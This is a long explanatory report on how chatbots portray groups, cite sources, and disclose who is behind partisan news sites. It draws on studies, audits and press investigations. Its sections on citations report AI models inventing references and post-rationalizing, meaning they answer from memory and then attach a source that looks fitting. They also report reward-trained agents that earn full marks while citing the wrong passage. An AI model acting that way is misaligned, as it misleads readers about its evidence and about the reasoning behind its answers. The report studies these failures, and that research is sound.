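Users can also ask a model to answer as a conservative, a Catholic or a follower of Marx would. This implicitly labels the answer as what such people think.

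*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) counts a model's imitation of a group as a caricature if it is recognisably different from the model's ordinary answer and exaggerates the group's supposed traits. Difference alone is not a fault, since a socialist and a libertarian should sound different on taxes, but a socialist who also brings up class struggle when asked about holiday plans is a caricature. GPT-4's imitations were especially prone to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalised groups, or when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

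An imitation can also be too uniform. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared models' answers with those of real people and found that the models' answers varied less for every group and type of question. For example, if 70 of 100 Catholics in a parish oppose a law and 30 support it, a model that writes 100 replies against the law gives the majority's view but leaves out the minority's.

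The same study compared the models' answers with what group members wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations, plausibly because outsiders write much of the text about a group. The models tended to give more realistic answers when given a name common among Black men or women than when the identity was stated outright.

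*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested how well five models could simulate social groups. Two of them gave answers that were further from the groups' real opinions than random answers would have been.

These studies concern living groups, whose members researchers can survey. That isn't possible with Rawls, and there is much less evidence on whether models caricature individual thinkers. In interviews for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers complained that models knew many facts but expressed philosophical ideas imprecisely and blandly. One said the answers reinforce the status quo instead of offering a real challenge, which is the opposite problem from caricature. Claude Sonnet 3.5's generic version of Rawls fits that complaint. Someone who hasn't read *A Theory of Justice* could not tell that the proposals attributed to Rawls lacked what made his theory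 distinctive.

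## When a model cites a source, did the answer come from it?

A citation can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may exist but not support the sentence, or it may support the sentence even though the model never used it. In the rent-control answer, a model could invent a housing study, cite a real study about evictions, or write the sentence from memory and then attach Kholodilin's review. A reader can catch the invented study by searching for it and the misused one by reading it. But a reader who opens Kholodilin's review will find the claim there and can't tell that the model wrote it from memory.

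### Sources that do not exist

Models invent the most references when they can't search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Many of the invented references paired a real author with a made-up title, so a familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real.

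Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it answered only about half the time, so about one in five of the references it gave was fabricated.

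Models invent far fewer citations when they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the models had invented only 1% to 2% of the web addresses they cited.

Models from 2024 and 2025 had higher rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that ten systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The paper counted a link as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. That rule also counts links to real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them.

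Long lists of links were no more reliable than short ones. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent gave 41 per question and invented 3.5%. Most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University got much worse results in an earlier test. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reports that the centre gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

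The companies have since replaced many of those models. The task was also unusual because the tools had to find the origin of someone else's words, whereas a chatbot normally cites pages for its own sentences. The drop from the Tow Center's figures to 1% or 2% therefore reflects both real progress and a change of test.

Software can remove most of the remaining broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether a link loads and let them correct their answers. The share of links that were broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

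### Sources that do not support the sentence

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Researchers usually measure this with two scores, citation recall and citation precision. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined both for automatic testing.

Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported.

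Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the set of passages it cites and *c* one of them, and let *φ* be 1 when a text supports the sentence and 0 when it doesn't. The citation *c* is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant.

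Here is an invented answer about rent control with three sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords who came under San Francisco's 1994 law cut rental supply by 15%. | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| That law reduced displacement, and 12 of 16 studies found that rent control cuts supply. | Diamond, Kholodilin, an article on zoning | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
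| Rent control shrinks a city's total housing stock. | Diamond | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three sentences are fully supported, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 60%. The second sentence needs both Diamond and Kholodilin, because each supports only half of it, but it would still be fully supported without the zoning article.

The rule treats a source as irrelevant if it supports only half of a sentence that another source fully supports, although a reader might find the source useful. A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a retrieved passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues score the quality of the answer separately.

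They also tried adding the citations afterwards. When ChatGPT answered from five retrieved passages, its citation recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers were almost as accurate, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

Recent systems still often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the reports of deep research agents. For the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time. For two leading models, this rate fell by about 42% on average as the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

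Many of these failures are partial. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real papers that three models had cited in answers to open biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The share of wrong papers was 10.6% when a different model judged the citations.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can give a correct answer without citing sources that fully support it. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of 1,609 factual questions. About 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations.

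Webb's company, Oumi, sells tools for building the kind of model that judged whether the sources supported the claims. The model also checked claims against only the fragments of text that Google's links highlighted, and the rest of a page might have supported a claim. Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that the answer key contains errors.

In one case, Google's AI overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview had three links, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald. The first was a Facebook page that gave no opening date, the second was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

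The same article reports that "ungrounded" answers rose from 37% to 56% of correct answers when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But Webb's account shows that these are shares of all answers to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare. The shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is large either way, but 158 questions is a small sample.

Answers about the news have similar problems. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

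An answer can also draw on a source without citing it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For 14% to 53% of claims, the only support was in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned, and these were the least accurate. They may have come from what the model learned in training, but the study couldn't confirm that.

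### Support without use

Even if a model's citations have perfect recall and precision, its answer may not have come from the cited sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes citation correctness from citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the sentence. The table shows the four possible combinations for the question "What is the capital of Germany?", to which the model answers "Berlin".

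| | The passage supports the answer | The passage does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the passage** | It reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", takes the answer from there and cites it. | It reads that the German parliament meets in Berlin, guesses that Berlin is the capital and cites that passage. |
| **The model did not use the passage** | It already knows the answer and cites the first passage because it agrees. | It already knows the answer and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". |

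Only the top-left case is faithful under their formal definition, which requires both support and use. Both cases in the bottom row are post-rationalization: the model has its answer first, then attaches a source that seems to fit. The two cases on the left produce the same text, so readers can't tell them apart by checking the citation against the passage.

Whether an answer came from the cited source matters more for contested questions than for simple facts. A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is Germany's capital has no reason to care, because the cited passage supports the answer whether or not the model read it. But a model that already leans against rent control could cite one of the 12 studies that found a fall in supply and skip the three that found no effect. The citation would be correct, but the reader would wrongly think that the model's view came from the study.

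Whether an answer came from its cited source also matters when the source changes. Suppose a party drops its opposition to nuclear power, and a chatbot cites the party's new manifesto but answers from the party's old reputation. Answering this way produced correct citations before the party changed its position, but now the manifesto no longer supports the answer.

### The planting probe

Since the text alone can't reveal post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested for it by changing the passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, refined the method, which works like the swap tests for party names:

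1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. The original source stays in the prompt.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

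In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Some citations might move without any planted words, so the researchers subtract a control in which they leave the words out:

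$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
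| A passage from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| A passage already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

In the last row, the planted words made the model less likely to cite the altered passage, though it still did so 84% of the time. That rate is high because the row counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. Without the control, this would look like the worst result.

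The control in the first row has to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt at the settings used. The researchers chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it for this sentence. Khan and Bhuyan use the version in the first row as their main measure.

Wallat and colleagues had reported much higher rates for Command R+, a larger model built for answering from documents. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was random. Their experiment had no control and counted only the reruns in which the model repeated its earlier statement. The models and the planted text also differed, so the gap between 57% and 14% doesn't show that citations have become more faithful.

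### Rewarding correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers and software rewards the ones that match a known correct answer. The table shows the attributable rate for each model in percentage points.

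| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

All four models moved their citations much less on RAGTruth than on the first three sets. Those sets draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth draws on other web pages and has longer answers, so it's unclear what caused the difference. A rate measured on one set of questions can't be taken as a model's general rate.

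No agent clearly improved on the base model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, and not when measured in two other ways. The lack of improvement makes sense because the training gave full marks to an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they could reliably detect a change of about seven points, which is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions. They could therefore have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. For Search-R1 on those questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

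The agents also could not run their own searches, which they had been trained to do. They received five fixed passages instead, so the evidence was the same for every model. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. All four models are small by current standards, and no one has published the same controlled test on a leading commercial model.

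### What a moved citation proves

When a citation moves to the cartoon, the second citation is plainly bad, but it is less certain that the first was unfaithful. The model may have taken its first answer from the article about Ledger and cited it for that reason, then cited the cartoon on the second run because of the planted words. The probe shows that matching words can decide which passage a model cites, so the first citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

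Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. After the planting, the altered passage does contain words from the answer, and the prompt told the model to use only the passages, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. They haven't checked by hand how many cases this explains.

An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either. The model may have produced the answer from its training data, then cited the original passage because it matched the answer better than one with four stray words at the end. The attributable rate is therefore best read as a measure of how easily surface wording misdirects citations, not as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

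Evidence from inside a model supports the suspicion about matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to find which parts controlled whether it added a citation.

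One important part of the model's internal state was at the word "Uganda" in the question, where the model detected that the same name had appeared in the document. Changing that part could switch the citation on or off. If the citation depended on producing the answer from the document, Van Dort and Heuss expected the internal state at the answer, "Kampala", to matter more than it did. They conclude that a separate process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites the document. They studied one small model and very short questions, so larger models may work differently.

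### Removing passages to see what they did

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this into two scores. Let *C* now be all the text the model received, *E* the cited part and *r* the sentence it wrote. Then

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

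The drop is large if the model becomes much less likely to write the sentence without the cited text, which suggests that the text was necessary. The hold is near or above zero if the cited text alone is enough. Adding the two gives the overall score:

$$\text{score} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In an invented example, a model gives a sentence a probability of 0.50 with all the text, 0.05 without the cited passage and 0.40 with only that passage. With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the score is 2.08. If the model had already learned the fact in training, the probabilities might be 0.50, 0.45 and 0.50. The score would then be only 0.11, even though the passage supports the sentence just as well.

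As with any removal test, a low score doesn't rule the passage out, since another retrieved page may report the same finding.

Removal tests need a control too, since taking away any text can make an answer worse. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) compares removing the cited items with removing an equal number of uncited ones that the system could plausibly have retrieved. Only the difference in effect counts as evidence that the cited items mattered.

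These tests can contradict citations that look correct. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model answered a question about the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood and cited exactly the two documents in the answer key. Removing one of them barely changed the output, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and some of the changes may have been minor.

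*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model by removing one news article at a time from its prompts, 1,303 times in all. Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly (0.215) with changes in the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning was a poor guide to which articles had affected the forecast.

Removing text can also identify which passages to cite. Chuang and colleagues compared their method with ContextCite, which removes random parts of the text many times and estimates which parts the answer depended on. With Llama-3.1-8B and 256 removals per answer, ContextCite's average F1, which combines citation precision and recall, was 68.9 out of 100. The same model scored 19.7 when it named its own sources. The drawback of ContextCite is that the model has to process the prompt hundreds of times for one answer.

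### Training models to cite better

Chuang and colleagues reduced that burden by using the removal score in training. Their system proposes ten sets of citations for each sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to prefer it. Combining this training with the same selection when the model answers raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1. They had to guard against the model raising its score by citing more text. The benchmark measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so the gain doesn't by itself show that the citations became more faithful.

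Other training methods add a reward for citations to the reward for correct answers. In a simplified version of the formula in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the total is

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{evidence}}$$

where the answer reward is 1 or 0, the evidence reward runs from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how much the evidence counts. If *α* is 0.3, a correct answer earns 1.0 with full evidence and 0.7 with none, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the model cites.

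*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also rewards a model when its cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. It subtracts points for irrelevant citations, since a model could otherwise earn the reward by citing everything it retrieved.

Both methods check whether the evidence supports the answer, so a model that answers from memory and then finds a good source can still get the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising the model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. They haven't tried this yet, and a model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage without using its sources any more than before. To test the proposal fairly, researchers would have to train a model with planted words and then test it with passage removal.

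Until a service has run such tests, "pages that support this" would be a more accurate label for its links than "sources". Readers can open a page to check whether it supports the answer, but not whether the model used it to produce the answer, as "sources" implies.

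## Do answers say who is behind their sources?

A chatbot can cite a real source that supports its claim and that it actually used, yet leave the reader unaware of whose interests the source serves. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska has done about fentanyl. The chatbot finds an article on the Alaska Navigator, which describes itself as "independent news covering the Last Frontier", and replies that Sullivan "is leading efforts to combat fentanyl trafficking". The link works, and the chatbot took those words from the article.

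But the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. One Nation is a political nonprofit that has given over $70 million this election cycle to the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund. Sullivan, a Republican, was in a close race for re-election. The Navigator article's only evidence was his vote for a 2025 bill that 84 senators supported. He didn't sponsor the bill, and became a co-sponsor about a week before it passed.

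Researchers call such sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground beef. They have a political purpose but pass themselves off as independent local news. *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reported that by June 2024 these sites outnumbered the websites of American newspapers. Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) found that both the left and the right were taking up the tactic.

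Chatbots make it easier for a site to hide who is behind it. The Alaska Navigator names One Nation in small, faint type at the bottom of the site, but someone who reads a chatbot's summary may never open the site to see it.

### Seven chatbots and twelve partisan sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots reveal such ties. Its analysts published the audit in Politico on September 25, 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the main figures. The analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. Their election prompts involved twelve partisan sites that look like local news, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning.

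In 81 answers (48.2%), the citations included at least one of these sites. In 7.7% of all answers, such a site was the only source named in the text, even if other links followed. Only one answer called a cited site partisan.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
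| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

With 24 answers each, most of the differences between chatbots are too small to mean much. Copilot and Claude are one answer apart.

NewsGuard built the test around the twelve sites, so the 48.2% is also not the rate for election questions in general. A question about a race that none of the sites covered could hardly have produced a link to them. The lack of warnings is more informative because it concerns only the 81 answers that cited one of the sites, and 80 of those gave no indication of the site's politics.

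Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to 48.2%, so no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a browser extension that labels the sources in chatbot answers and its own news chatbot, so it gains if people distrust other chatbots. Politico published the audit but did not replicate it. Anyone can count links to a fixed list of sites, but NewsGuard chose both the list and the prompts.

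### A newspaper about one candidate

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises an October 2026 investigation in which NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar pattern. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of the answers, about half the total, cited a network of supposed local news sites that promote Democrats.

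When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district "care about affordability", ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code, which software reads but visitors don't normally see, labels the stories as news articles.

ChatGPT's statement might be true. But ranking candidates by how much detail is available about their plans favors whoever publishes the most, and in this case someone had set up a publication for one candidate.

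The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting a different Democrat. Each candidate also has a second site that publishes only opinion articles in their favour. The security firm VisionHeight linked the ten news sites to a group of 37 that also promotes other candidates, mostly Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them.

### A voter guide written for chatbots

The Ballot Brief's owner is known, but the site's political interest is less clear. Ben Torres Ezrick built it to inform voters about thousands of candidates and to attract chatbots. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot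 Brief too.

AI agents gathered the site's information, and the Post found many mistakes in it. The site merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that error to the Post.

凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, adds that AI had generated 16% of the sources the chatbots cited. Torres Ezrick told the Post that Microsoft's AI systems had cited the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

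Werdmuller worries about a rightward slant because Torres Ezrick was recently chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service popular with the right. But none of the mistakes Werdmuller quotes shows a slant. The label "run by a former Rumble executive" would be true but might lead readers to suspect a bias that no one has demonstrated. They would learn more from a label such as "AI compiled these profiles, and some contain errors".

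### Where a source enters an answer

To disclose who is behind a source, a model has to notice the question somewhere between the user's prompt and the finished answer. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, recorded what happens in between. On each of the 18 days up to the 2026 midterms, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Each answer went through four steps:

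1. The model wrote its own web searches. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and barely looked for polls.
2. The search returned a list of pages.
3. The model read pages from the list and decided which were useful.
4. It cited a handful of them. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's were to news, and it almost never cited government or campaign sites.

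The first step, choosing search terms, affects which interests are represented in the sources. A search for a candidate's positions seems more likely than a search for polls to turn up a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which publishes only candidates' positions. The user normally doesn't choose the search terms and may not see them.

Campaign sites are partisan too, but their names show whose interests they serve. GPT's frequent links to candidates' own sites are therefore less misleading than a single link to the Alaska Navigator.

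Commercial interests reach answers through cited sources, just as political ones do. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls. Kalshi earns money from that betting, so it benefits when chatbots present its odds as news.

Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when asked the same question on the same day, so an audit of one chatbot reveals little about which sources another uses. Labelling only the cited pages would also miss some of the influence, since answers can draw on pages they don't cite, as the donated conversations in the previous section showed.

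### Foreign propaganda, where chatbots did better

Chatbots sometimes do identify the interest behind a claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each story, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

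The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a page of search results passed if at least one relevant link avoided repeating the story uncritically. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context.

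The chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so they did not do better by avoiding propaganda outlets. In some answers they also told the user where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures in circulation seemed to come from China's state media and accounts linked to them. In NewsGuard's audit, 80 of the 81 answers lacked this kind of disclosure.

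A count of citations can mislead because it doesn't show whether an answer explains who is behind its sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. Citing RT, a Russian state broadcaster, is reasonable in an answer about what the Kremlin claims, provided the answer explains what RT is.

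Models can also name the wrong source. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine and that pro-Russian sites had spread. Looking up who owns *Le Point* would not have shown who was behind the story.

Several things could explain why the chatbots did so much better here than with partisan local news. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, and researchers have long kept lists of state-run outlets. But a claim that a candidate cares about affordability is hard to debunk, and a site promoting that candidate may be only weeks old. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Many House races probably have that mix of sources.

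AI tools can still repeat new falsehoods, including while people are voting. On October 20, 2026, during early voting, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. This one case doesn't overturn NPR's result.

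### What a model would need to name an owner

A model needs a record of who runs a site to name its owner, and these records are scattered. Popular Information identified One Nation's six sites through disclosures in their Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non profits and PACs that spent 14 million* used financial disclosures to trace payments to an older network of nearly 1,300 sites back to groups with ties to conservative megadonors. US nonprofits file these disclosures only after the financial year ends, which is often too late for voters.

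Public records don't always show who is behind a source. One Nation does not have to name its donors, so a model could identify the owner of the Alaska Navigator but not the people who paid for it. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes the California Courier, which discloses neither its owner nor its funding but appears to have ties to a network of conservative organisations. In such cases, "I couldn't find out who runs this site" is an accurate and useful disclosure.

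A model can also report what it finds on a site, even without an ownership record. For example, ChatGPT could have told users that all 16 stories on the Kalamazoo Beacon's site were about one candidate, which was most of what they needed to know about it.

The model also has to search for the record by looking up the publisher as well as the topic. It can't rely on the site's own description, since the Alaska Navigator calls itself independent. Names can be confusing too. The Juneau Independent is a local newspaper with no connection to the Alaska Independent, a partisan site run by American Independent Media. A search may also find nothing until someone reports on a site. The newspaper reported on the partisan sites on August 7, 2026, ten weeks after the Alaska Independent's web address was registered.

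Finally, the model needs a rule for when to mention the owner, because adding a note to every link would bury the notes that matter. One sensible rule is to mention the owner when knowing it would change how far a reader should believe the claim. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{source publishes the claim} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{source publishes the claim} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

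Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a senator is or isn't a leader on fentanyl, then reads that he is. With invented numbers:

| Publisher | Would publish it if true | Would publish it if false | *LR* | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent newspaper | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| Site that promotes the senator | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

The promotional site would publish the claim whether or not it was true, so reading it there should hardly change anyone's mind. A reader who mistakes the site for a newspaper ends up 92% confident in the claim instead of 51%, and naming the owner would prevent that error. An answer that cites the same site for the election date doesn't need to name the owner, because the owner has no reason to give its own supporters the wrong date.

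The rule has to apply to every publisher, because a model that flagged only one party's sites would itself be biased. A respected newspaper's report on its owner's other businesses would also need a note.

### Ratings from outside, and who rates the raters

Until chatbots label their sources themselves, another company can do it. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. A link to TASS, the Russian state news agency, appears with a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

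New sites are a problem for any such service. NewsGuard states that its ratings cover sources with more than 95% of online engagement, but a site built for chatbots can have great influence with hardly any human visitors. The ratings could therefore miss a new site like Ballot Brief.

In June the company went further and launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 sources it rates as reliable. The chatbot still needs to disclose who is behind those sources. According to NewsGuard (2026), they include think tanks and opinion sites from across the political spectrum, which have interests too. Its answers also don't show which sources the company left out.

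NewsGuard therefore audits chatbots, sells a remedy for the faults it finds and competes with the companies it audits. Its press release for the extension put the share of false claims that leading chatbots repeat at 28.79%, while the release for its own chatbot put it at 35%. The figures may cover different periods and models, since the company's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that results depend on timing and system updates. Neither release compares chatbots with ordinary search, which chatbots outperformed in NPR's test.

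The ratings also have political opponents. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft about what he called a "censorship cartel" and asked about their dealings with NewsGuard. NewsGuard says it judges every site by the same nine apolitical criteria. But people apply those criteria, and human rating services sometimes disagree sharply, as in the comparison that Hernandes and Corsi cite, so a site's label can depend on which service a chatbot or a user picks.

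Much of this dispute concerns scores, which combine many judgements into one number. A statement of ownership is easier to check. For example, readers don't have to trust NewsGuard to confirm that the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group that supports Senate Republicans, because One Nation's name is at the bottom of the site.

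## Can a model report its own leaning and what shaped its answer?

Readers can't tell which way a chatbot leans just from knowing who runs its sources. The chatbot could add a remark such as "I lean towards this view because most economists hold it," but this would be accurate only if the model has a leaning that stays much the same from one conversation to the next and can tell what produced its answer.

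### The same questions from a different asker

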